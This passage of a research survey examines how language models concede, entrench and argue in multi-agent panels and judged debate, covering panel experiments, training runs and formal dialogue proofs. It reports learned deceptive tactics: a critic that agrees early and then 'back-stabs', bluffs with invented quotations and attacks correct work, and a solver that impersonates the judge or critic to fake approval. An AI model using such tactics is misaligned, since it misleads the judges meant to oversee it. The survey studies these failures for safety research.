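Bertalanič and Fortuna also had copies revise their answers alone. These teams were more accurate than the debating teams in all six comparisons, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In another control, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen did better on mathematics after reading this (63.2%) than after reading its peers' reasoning about the problem it was solving (58.8%).

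Other studies are more favorable to discussion. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, found that panels of three did 1.4 to 4.8 points worse when each copy revised alone than when the copies discussed their answers. But they counted ties as wrong answers, and copies working alone tied more often. When they instead gave ties the partial credit expected from picking one of the tied answers at random, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of the benefit of discussion in that study therefore came from helping copies agree.

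### The cost of preventing bad concessions

Li and colleagues studied 6,925 discussions of MMLU-Pro questions, mostly among copies of three small models. They found 253 *collapses*, in which a majority that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. They then recalculated the results for the 6,525 discussions among open models as if each panel had kept its first majority answer. This would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points.

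GPT-4o often changed its answers alone, so some of those 804 corrections might have occurred without any discussion. The calculation exaggerates what the models gained from one another because it compares discussion with keeping every first answer. It still shows that counting only the bad concessions can make a harmful rule look good.

How often a model changes its answer is also a poor guide to the quality of those changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama's panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.2% for Claude's.

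Researchers have tried several instructions that might stop models from giving up right answers while still letting them correct wrong ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested one based on a finding from political science that people answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they are paid to be right. The prompt offered each model a payoff of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and instructed it to maximise its total. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. They received no actual reward, and the prompt still asked for an updated answer.

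Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, instead used prompts to give models different personalities. The prompts had eight levels, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who seeks agreement even if it makes answers less accurate. The paper defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. In debates with a judge, this includes the judge repeating a polished argument without evaluating it. The experiments used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on common-sense and MMLU-Pro questions.

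Without these prompts, panels of two often failed to adopt a right answer that one member already had. On the common-sense questions, when two copies of Llama disagreed and one was right, they failed to agree on the right answer 86% of the time. This figure includes debates that were still unresolved after five rounds, so it does not measure how often the right copy gave way. Models that abandoned right answers more often also tended to score higher for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90. But GPT-5-mini assigned those scores after being told to look for models that changed their responses to match others, so the two measures overlap.

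Pairs of peacemakers usually did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two personalities, but the evidence for this is weak. When two copies of Qwen debated the common-sense questions, the best combination scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without personality prompts. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best, scoring 82.1% compared with 81.0% without the prompts. The researchers tried 81 combinations for that pair, so the best one could easily have gained a point by chance.

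Hao and colleagues identified the model copies most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted them to think independently. In the riskiest fifth, the share of answers that switched from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the share that switched from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points. Accuracy did not detectably change. When they used the answer key to select only copies that had started with the right answer, the same kind of prompt reduced switches from right to wrong by 13.6 points in the highest-risk group, but nobody has the answer key in a real debate. A prompt to stand firm can therefore make models concede less often without making their concessions a better indication of which answer is right.

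### Confidence that rises during a debate

Models seem to have the opposite problem when experimenters assign them opposing sides. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. Each debater privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches.

The two debaters' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50% however strong the debaters are. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident that they had won.

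The models may have thought they were better than their opponents, so Prasad and Nguyen also had them debate copies of themselves. Average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the odds were exactly even, it rose from 50% to 57.1%. Most of that increase came after the second speech, and the rise after the third was not statistically significant.

Each debater gave its estimate before reading the opponent's latest speech, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This imbalance could explain some overconfidence but does not easily explain why confidence grew, because the extra speech was a smaller share of the debate with each estimate.

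Prompting debaters to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise in their confidence to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling them that they faced a highly skilled opponent limited the rise to 6.7 points.

The study does not show that the debaters refused to concede when they should have, because nobody established which side was right. The AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried gave inconsistent verdicts, sometimes on the same debate. The debaters estimated their chances of winning, which is different from believing their own arguments. A debater who expects to win is probably less inclined to concede, but the experiment did not test this.

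### A measure of entrenchment

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures entrenchment without needing a known answer. If someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to raise that to 80% after more thought, they should already say 80%. It should therefore be impossible to predict a rational person's next change of mind from their current opinion. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

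The score comes from fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

A rational reasoner would, on average, have a score M of zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which indicates entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will move 5 points further upward, on average, than one that starts at 30%.

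He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about contested opinions, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. In forecasting, where events later revealed the answers, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

In other set-ups, two copies of a model argued for opposite sides. A pooled analysis found less entrenchment in these debates than in solitary reasoning, but the benefit depended on the subject. Debate had the lower entrenchment score in 15 of 18 comparisons on forecasting, 10 of 18 on contested opinions and only 5 of 18 on paper reviews. These scores are per step, and a turn in a debate may not be equivalent to a step in one model's reasoning.

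GPT-4o read each transcript as an independent observer and recorded after every step how likely it found the claim, so the beliefs did not come directly from the debaters. The result therefore suggests that hearing both sides can keep a reader from drifting further towards its first opinion. This is encouraging for judged debate, but it does not mean that either debater became more willing to concede.

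### How one model can show both failures

GPT-4o-mini gave up correct answers in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In policy debates against other models, it began 75% confident that it would win. These results are compatible because the tasks differed.

The first difference is the role the prompt assigned. In the panels, models received other models' solutions as advice and had to give an updated answer. In the policy debates, each model had one side to argue. Models often do what such prompts suggest. When He and colleagues told models to argue only for their existing belief, entrenchment increased in forecasting, but telling them to question their beliefs made little difference overall.

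Panel members also share a goal, whereas a debater in a zero-sum debate has a reason to keep arguing even after finding an objection convincing.

The measures also differed, since the panel studies recorded which answer a model chose, while Prasad and Nguyen recorded how confident a model was of winning. A debater could become more confident of winning while privately moving towards its opponent's view, just as a lawyer can think a client is guilty and still expect an acquittal. Similarly, models told to be friendly in Qian's panels expressed strong agreement without changing their answers.

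These explanations are tentative because none of the seven studies tested the same model in both a panel and a zero-sum debate on the same questions. If they are right, a model's tendency to concede is not fixed, so a developer could not measure it once and rely on the result. When debaters can declare their own defeat, as they can in PERSUASIO, rewriting the prompt could change who wins.

### From panels to judged debate

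The findings that depend least on the panel format are probably the safest to apply to judged debate. Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again, and a specific false argument can persuade them to give up a correct answer. Both could happen with a single opponent.

Findings about the influence of numbers in panels are harder to apply to debate. Each panel member gives the answer that seems right to it, so the members' disagreement is some evidence of a mistake. When experimenters assign the sides in a debate, the opponent disagrees whatever the truth is, so its disagreement is not evidence and only its arguments matter. A debater that deferred to its opponent as it would to a panel would concede prematurely.

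A panel member that refuses to correct itself casts a wrong vote, but in a debate the judge can still accept an objection that a debater rejects. A ban on conceding would therefore not necessarily lose the corrections that Li and colleagues counted. Permanent concessions could do more damage. GPT-4o switched answers 960 times after seeing its peers' answers, and in 295 of those cases it gave up a right answer. A commitment store that did not allow retractions would have held the model to all 295 mistakes.

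Developers could measure whether their own debaters concede to arguments or to pressure. They could give a debater objections they know to be sound, objections they know to be unsound, and requests to reconsider that contain no objection, then compare how often it concedes to each. They would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the prompt or the model.

Most of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and several of the others from later that year. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newer models they included were not uniformly better. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. When they reconsidered those questions alone, they changed 12% of their answers. But when they saw their peers' answers, they switched on 22% of the questions where they had otherwise kept their answers, making 40 corrections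 and 39 new errors. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone.

Li and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, its panels lost fewer of their correct majorities (2.2%, compared with 3.1% at the lower level) but also corrected fewer of their wrong ones (12%, compared with 16%).

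## What training to win does to concession

The models in the panel studies were not rewarded for winning a judge's verdict. When verdicts are used as rewards, training reinforces whatever behavior wins, and that can change how a debater concedes. No one has compared concession rules by training debaters under them. The best evidence comes from experiments published in 2026, which mainly tested whether a critic makes solutions more accurate.

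### A critic that agreed and then attacked

In July 2026, a team from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, reported on debates in the propose-critique format. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a judge ruled on the solution. The open model Qwen3-30B played both Alice and Bob. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or a fixed copy of the debaters' own model. The two-turn version ended with Bob's critique, while the four-turn version added a reply from Alice and another turn for Bob.

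Alice's solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, she did better than when she trained without a critic, but worse than when the team rewarded her for matching the true answers. The gain is tentative because the plots come from a single random seed and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for training without a critic.

Bob learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh, emotive language. He called correct solutions incomplete, or said they fell short of a proof. In the four-turn run with the weaker judge, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The stronger judge also came to reject more of them, but more slowly.

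In the four-turn version, Bob also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in his last turn, after Alice had replied. The team calls this a "back-stab".

Bob's retraction carried no penalty because his reward depended only on the verdict about Alice's solution. Suppose a false objection persuades the judge 50% of the time if Alice cannot answer it, but only 20% of the time if she can. Bob does better to save the objection for the end, and agreeing with her in the meantime fills his turn without giving her anything to refute. A penalty for reversing would change his decision only if it outweighed the advantage of speaking last.

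A simple commitment store would have deleted the debater's earlier agreement, but the transcript kept it, and the weaker judge still sided with him. This counts against the view that judges can catch debaters changing their story even when they cannot follow the argument. But the judge's task was to evaluate the solution, and a judge told to look for reversals might have done better.

Alice kept improving anyway, presumably because correct solutions still won more often than wrong ones, which is all that the defence-attorney argument requires.

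The team chose this format partly because models agreed too easily in the alternative, where each debater proposes a solution instead of being assigned a side. The models often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial details. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report abandoning a similar format because debaters scored only on their own answers had no reason to engage with each other. The shared answer may be correct, but agreement gives the judge no way to detect a mistake that both models make.

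### Limiting the critic's words

Kenton and colleagues published Google DeepMind's training experiment in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on harder problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| What determined Alice's reward | Her peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 72.6% |
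| The judge, after also reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers. The last row comes from a single run. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the comparison is, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

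These results depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding them. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and used bold text, but Alice's accuracy did not collapse.

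The limits may explain why this judge stayed reliable while the one in the MATS experiment did not. The MATS critic could write up to 768 tokens, perhaps 500 words. Kenton and colleagues point to a different cause: the MATS model could solve most of its problems before training. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. Short critiques may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

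### Permission to confirm a correct solution

The DeepMind experiment comes closest to testing permitted concession. Three of its four main debate runs used the "Honest Broker" prompt, which told Bob to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. The fourth used the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, which told him never to suggest that Alice was right.

Bob was allowed to concede, and early in training he frequently did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved in the same adversarial way under both prompts.

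The critic's reward discouraged him from conceding. If he confirmed a correct solution and all eight of the judge's votes went to Alice, he earned nothing. If he complained that the problem had not specified real or complex numbers and won one of the eight votes, he earned 0.125. Such complaints rarely won a majority, but training compared several critiques of the same solution, so it favored a complaint that won even one vote over a concession that won none.

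In one transcript from 60% of the way through training, for example, Alice correctly found the two values of x that made three logarithms a geometric sequence. Bob said she was wrong and described her "single, outcome-changing error". Both prompts use that phrase for what he should look for if he thinks she is wrong, but he repeated it and ignored the condition. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled for Alice.

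In a separate experiment, the model underlying Bob learned to tell good solutions from bad ones reasonably well when the researchers used the true answers to reward it for classifying them correctly. They also tried rewarding Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong. He improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. A reward for truth would remove Bob's reason to avoid conceding when Alice is right, but it requires true answers, which developers won't have on the tasks where they most need debate.

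The comparison between prompts shows that telling a critic to concede is not enough to make it concede when the reward punishes concession. It does not show what would happen if concessions were rewarded. The researchers tried allowing draws, which worked no better than training Alice without a critic, but they give few details. They also do not report how often Bob's early concessions were deserved, so some of the concessions he learned to stop making may have been premature.

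Alice had no such permission. In a version where she could reply to Bob, her prompt told her to try her hardest to argue against his critique. The judge ruled only on her original answer, so she would have gained nothing by correcting it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the effects of letting trained debaters change their minds.

When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to invent concessions. Her solutions began to include remarks written as if by the judge or by Bob, who was not taking part. In one, "Bob" checks her steps and finds no flaws in her logic. The judge accepted her answer, which was wrong. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained this kind of impersonation. A record of concessions therefore has to be set up so that only the debater who is conceding can enter the concession.

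### Selecting critiques without training the critic

If training teaches critics to stop conceding, developers might prefer to leave the critic untrained. In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment estimated how much a stronger critic adds. To do this, it selected among responses instead of training a model. For each question, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then estimated the chance that each solution was correct.

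To imitate a solver that has learned to win, the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If there are N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution with rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The same method picks the critiques that do Alice the most damage, so the researchers could strengthen either player separately.

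On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made Alice win more often but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this loss, but strengthening the critic made almost no further difference. A round of rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles, and lowered it on formal proofs. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary ones, and little from picking the most damaging one.

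These findings cover only 28 questions, and the researchers could not rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. The findings also conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs without a critic. Unlike training, which can develop new tactics, selection can find only those the original model sometimes uses, so it probably understates both what a trained solver would exploit and what a trained critic would add.

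The study cannot show whether an untrained critic would make useful concessions, because its prompts forbade both players to concede. Its transcripts do suggest that admitting a mistake can hurt a critic's credibility. To save money, the researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, so critics often raised several supposed flaws, realised they were wrong, and only then found a real one. The researchers thought the judge would be suspicious by that point. If so, these critics were penalised for retracting honestly, even though the MATS critic retracted dishonestly without penalty.

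One programming problem asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. In the simplest disputed case, a walker starts in the middle of three points in a line and has to reach both ends. Alice's formula gave 6 steps. The correct answer is 5. In one critique, the critic calculated 6 and conceded that the formula worked in this case, but insisted that it must fail elsewhere. The judge then gave Alice a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic calculated 4 and presented this as a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

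The second critique led to the right verdict but gave the wrong number. Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, if Bob's objection stated that the answer was 4, Alice could truthfully challenge it and win both the next round and the debate with a formula that was still false.

### Penalties for false criticism

The MATS team suggested penalizing Bob heavily whenever Alice can identify his critique as spurious. But Alice would gain by calling every critique spurious, so someone has to decide whether she is right. If the judge decides, the penalty depends on the judge Bob has learned to mislead.

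Suppose Bob earns nothing by conceding, 0.125 on average by attacking a correct solution, and 0.6 by raising a valid objection to a wrong one. The table shows which penalties would stop false attacks without discouraging valid objections.

| Judge | False attacks it recognises | Valid objections it wrongly calls spurious | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 25% | 20% | Between 0.5 and 3 |
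| Unreliable | 5% | 30% | None |

With the unreliable judge, a penalty must exceed 2.5 to deter false attacks, but any penalty above 2 makes Bob better off withholding valid objections. Rohin Shah raised a similar problem with Demski's scoring system.

A separate checker could help. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs and score the proofs. They noticed that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. So they trained a second model to check whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first model's reward by the second's rating. The average rating of the first model's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Because the second model supplied both the reward and these ratings, some of the improvement may reflect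 the first model learning to write criticism that the second rates highly.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model that wrote the proofs for admitting its own errors. It assessed each proof after writing it, and its reward was

0.76 × quality of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

A model that wrote a worthless proof could earn 0.24 by accurately explaining what was wrong with it, but nothing by claiming it was perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model had no reason to make mistakes in order to confess them. After training, the model usually identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete.

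This is evidence that training can teach a model to admit mistakes if it rewards admissions. It applies to debate only by inference, because the model had no opponent who gained from its admissions. Mathematicians also had to score proofs and criticisms by hand at first, although automatic labels replaced their scores in the last two rounds. To use the method on subjects where experts disagree, developers would need an equally reliable source of scores.

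### Simultaneous final statements

The MATS team also suggested having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. This addresses the *last-mover advantage*, the benefit of speaking when the opponent can no longer reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already used simultaneous speeches, in which each debater saw only what its opponent had said in previous turns.

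Simultaneous statements would stop Bob from tailoring his last attack to Alice's final statement, but he could still agree with her first and attack at the end. If he has said that her solution appears correct, she has nothing to answer in her final statement, and she won't see his reversal until it is too late to respond. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* made the same point about debaters who save their arguments for the last speech, and recommended combining simultaneous speeches with a ban on late arguments or with payments for another round.

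Kenton and colleagues explain in their post that Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he writes his critique, while she has to write a solution that will survive whatever he says. No change to the final turn can remove this advantage.

Giving Alice the last word may help more when the judge is weak. In one set of runs, the DeepMind team turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accused Bob in turn, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference.

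### Paying the critic to agree

Neither of the MATS team's suggestions gives Bob a positive reason to confirm a correct solution. The same commenter noted that concession makes little sense in propose-critique debates unless it earns some reward.

Elasky and colleagues plan to train debaters with a reward scheme that comes closer to this. In their existing experiments, which involve no training, the critic chooses whether to agree with the solution. Under the planned scheme, the debaters would compete for reward only when they disagreed. If they agreed, both would lose if they were wrong, and otherwise neither would gain or lose anything.

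Suppose every gain or loss is one point, and the judge settles disagreements correctly with probability j. Bob should then agree with a solution only if he thinks its chance of being correct is at least

2j ÷ (4j − 1).

If the judge is right 90% of the time, a debater should concede when he is at least 69% sure the opponent is right. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the debater needs to be 86% sure. If the judge guesses at random, the debater should concede only if he is certain. The scheme therefore rewards honest concessions most reliably when the judge is already accurate.

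It also requires someone to notice when both debaters are wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) reports that in one pairing of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of the difference, but the researchers concluded that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. In the two pairings where debate did not help, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. If such a judge also decided whether an agreement was mistaken, Alice and Bob could avoid most penalties by always agreeing.

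## Which dialogue rules have been shown to reach the right answer

Researchers have proved that some dialogue games are *sound*, meaning that every answer they reach is right, and *complete*, meaning that they reach every right answer. Such a proof can cover every conversation that follows the game's rules, whereas a training experiment shows only what one model learned under one reward. The players in these proofs are simple programs or idealised debaters, so the results apply to language models only by inference.

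They also depend on what "right" means. Researchers have called an answer right because

- it follows from everything the players know between them;
- it agrees with the arguments they put forward, after counting every attack on each one; or
- it is true.

Suppose Alice and Bob both trust a hospital database that contains the wrong dates. They could share everything they know, weigh every argument correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the drug. If Bob instead knows the dates are wrong and keeps quiet, their conclusion may be consistent with the arguments they put forward but not with what they know between them.

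### Which arguments stand

Most of the proofs rely on a theory from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It ignores what the arguments are about and looks only at which ones attack which. Take three arguments:

- A: The drug works, because patients who took it went home sooner.
- B: That comparison is unfair, because doctors gave the drug to the healthiest patients.
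- C: Doctors did not choose, because a computer assigned the patients.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands. B therefore falls, and A stands because its only attacker has fallen.

To state the rule exactly, say that a set of arguments S *defends* an argument if S attacks every attacker of that argument. Let F(S) be all the arguments that S defends. Starting from the empty set,

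F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

The set has stopped growing, so the rule accepts A and C. This rule is the most cautious of several in the theory. If B also attacked C, perhaps because a doctor remembered overruling the computer, every argument would have an attacker, so F(∅) would be empty and the rule would accept nothing. A judge who had to name a winner would need another way to decide.

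An argument that nobody attacks always stands, however weak it is. The rule therefore treats silence much as policy debate does.

### Two agents who tell each other everything relevant

Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, proved that two cooperating agents can reach the same conclusion as a single agent who holds all their beliefs. Each agent has a finite list of facts and rules, ranked by reliability. On its turn, it follows a fixed strategy:

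1. If it can build a new argument that bears on the question, using its own beliefs and what the other agent has said, it asserts that argument.
2. Otherwise, if it knows a rule that might help, it opens a smaller dialogue to look for the facts the rule needs.
3. Otherwise, it proposes to stop. The dialogue ends when both agents propose this in succession.

In their medical example, one agent holds a patient's records and the other represents her surgeon. The records show that she has breast pain, that the pain does not follow her monthly cycle, and that she is pregnant. The surgeon's agent knows two rules: such pain is a reason for a mammogram, and pregnancy is a reason against one. Neither agent can build either argument alone. After 17 moves they have built both. The argument against the mammogram wins because its least reliable part ranks above the least reliable part of the other argument.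 (Black and Hunter warn readers not to rely on the medicine.)

The proof covers any division of beliefs between the agents, including cases where each holds half of an argument. It also shows that the dialogue always ends, because the agents have a finite number of things to say and may not repeat themselves.

The agents have no moves for conceding or retracting, so their commitment stores only grow. These moves are unnecessary because an argument that loses to a stronger one stops counting even if no one withdraws it. The proof also assumes that agents assert only what they can support from their beliefs and the other agent's statements, and that they never hold back a relevant argument.

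A judge could check from the transcript that each move was legal, but not that an agent had said everything it should.

Pooled knowledge is not always the best standard for the right answer. In Black and Hunter's example, a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, and the better answer may be the one the consultant would reach alone.

Other proofs relax different assumptions. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni proved that a model covering several types of dialogue is sound under Dung's cautious rule and two alternatives. *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, by Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, covers dialogues in which speakers leave out premises and listeners fill them in wrongly. People and language models often do this, so the system is closer to ordinary debate.

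### Honest agents who still get it wrong

Agents who say less can reach the wrong answer without lying. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) studies agents that are "thoughtful", meaning they assert only claims that survive the counterarguments they know, and "skeptical", meaning they accept claims only on the same terms. An agent must concede a claim if it survives everything the agent knows and everything its opponent has said. Otherwise, the agent challenges the claim or, in some dialogues, asserts the opposite. Agents have no move for retracting a claim.

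One of their proofs, retold here with the drug trial, shows how this can go wrong. Alice knows that the trial's plan called for random assignment. She also knows that the hospital's computer was down that week, but not that this matters. Bob knows that the assignment could not have been random without the computer, but not that the computer was down. Alice says that the assignment was random and cites the plan. Bob knows nothing against this, so he accepts it, even though together they had enough information to reject it.

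The order of arguments can also change the result, so an agent could win by choosing what to say first. In a second example, one agent has two arguments for the same claim. If it gives the better one first, its opponent accepts the claim. If it gives the weaker one first, it reveals a premise that its opponent can use to attack both arguments, and the claim fails even if the better argument follows.

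Parsons and colleagues describe two attitudes to results that depend on the order in which agents speak. Someone who wants agents to be skilful persuaders may welcome this dependence. Someone who designs a protocol the way economists design auctions will want the result to depend on what the agents know instead. For AI debate, the second attitude seems right, because a developer who trains models on verdicts does not want to reward the choice of opening move.

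They then argue that the order in which the agents speak doesn't affect the outcome if and only if the agents accept exactly the claims their pooled knowledge supports. If the agents accept exactly those claims, order doesn't matter, because their pooled knowledge doesn't depend on who spoke first. The converse is less secure. Its proof assumes that if the agents missed a counterargument, some other legal conversation would have brought it out, but a strict protocol might never allow that conversation.

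The problem would disappear if both agents stated everything they know, but Parsons and colleagues consider this too inefficient. They would prefer agents to state only the facts relevant to the question, but they know of no systematic way to identify those facts in advance, because a connection between two facts may emerge at any time. For example, Alice could not have known that the broken computer mattered until Bob told her how the hospital assigned patients.

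### Keeping to the point

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, asked whether the arguments support the player who is ahead under his scoring rule. He judged this by the arguments put forward and any others the players could build from the same material, excluding private knowledge.

Prakken proved that, in a finite dialogue, the proponent is ahead exactly when the material in the dialogue supports the main claim under Dung's rule. The result requires that the players have made every counterargument the material allows and that nobody has conceded or retracted anything. Prakken excludes concessions and retractions because a player who makes them can lose despite having the arguments to win.

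The theorem holds with or without Prakken's rule of *relevance*, which keeps the dialogue focused. An attack is relevant only if it changes who is ahead, and a concession or retraction is relevant only if an attack in the same place would have done so. The turn passes as soon as the speaker takes the lead. Suppose Alice has dropped her claim that chance decided who got the drug and has given a new argument that puts her ahead. Bob may not attack the dropped claim, because winning that exchange would not change who is ahead.

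Under the rule, relevance depends only on the structure of the dialogue, not its content. Prakken gives "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" as an example of an argument that might pass.

Stricter rules can stop the right side from winning. Prakken found in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* that some rules work when the available information is fixed but fail when it changes during the dispute. For example, suppose each player may answer each argument only once. Alice makes an argument, Bob attacks it, and Alice defeats his attack. Her two arguments together now contain the premises for a better objection to the first, but Bob has already used his one reply to it. A ban on late arguments in AI debate would need an exception for objections that depend on something the opponent has just said.

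Requiring commitments to always be consistent can do similar damage. Suppose Alice's case depends on the two groups of patients being alike and the hospital's records being reliable. She first says that the groups were alike because a computer assigned the patients. When Bob questions this, she gives a different reason, that an auditor checked every record and found the groups alike. Bob then argues that the records were unreliable because no computer was used.

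Alice has a good reply: the records were reliable even without a computer, because the auditor checked them. But to make this reply she must accept that no computer was used, which contradicts her earlier statement. She would first have to withdraw that statement, and she can't do so under the relevance rule, because her second reason has made the first one irrelevant to who is ahead. If the players may use only arguments the existing material supports, she loses a debate she should win.

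This example shows, though only in a formal game, that a rule binding debaters to their statements can make the better case lose even when nobody lies. Allowing Alice to withdraw reasons she no longer uses would solve the problem here, but Prakken left open whether retractions would restore fairness in general.

### When debate finds the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used the strictest standard, the distance between the winning answer and the truth. In their model, *feature debate*, a long list of features describes the world, and both debaters can see the whole list. Each gives a number between 0 and 1 as its answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has had N turns. The judge starts with accurate background probabilities and updates correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which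 ones to reveal.

If the judge finishes with belief b and the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|.

The game is zero-sum, so each debater wants to be closer to the judge's final belief.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the right answer. Either debater can reveal all of those features alone, so neither gains by giving a false answer. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

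Suppose a bridge is safe only if ten bolts are all sound, and they are. The judge starts out thinking that each bolt is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If Alice has five turns, she can show the judge five sound bolts, while Bob says nothing about the bolts. The judge now puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%. Both debaters can see that it is safe, but each does best by answering 3%. If Alice had nine turns, the judge would reach 50%, and if she had ten, the judge would reach 100%.

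Kovařík and Carey call this an *unfair* question, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two other ways in which debate can fail:

- In an *unstable* debate, the outcome is uncertain until the end. Suppose ten switches control a lamp, which is on if an odd number of them are up. Until the judge knows the position of every switch, the chance that the lamp is on may stay at 50%. If the judge thinks each switch is probably down, every switch revealed to be up reverses a confident opinion.
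- With *distracting evidence*, Bob raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. He might point out a crack in the bridge, and Alice then has to spend a turn showing that engineers repaired it. Some problems take several turns to explain away.

Bob need not say anything false in any of these cases.

They also suggest that developers test a debate by running it again with the speakers in the opposite order. If the judge's final belief changes by δ when both debaters play well, the answer can be wrong by at least δ/2. For example, a change from 40% to 70% would imply a possible error of at least 15 percentage points. But a debate can pass this test and still give the wrong answer, as in the bridge example, where the judge finishes at 3% whoever speaks first.

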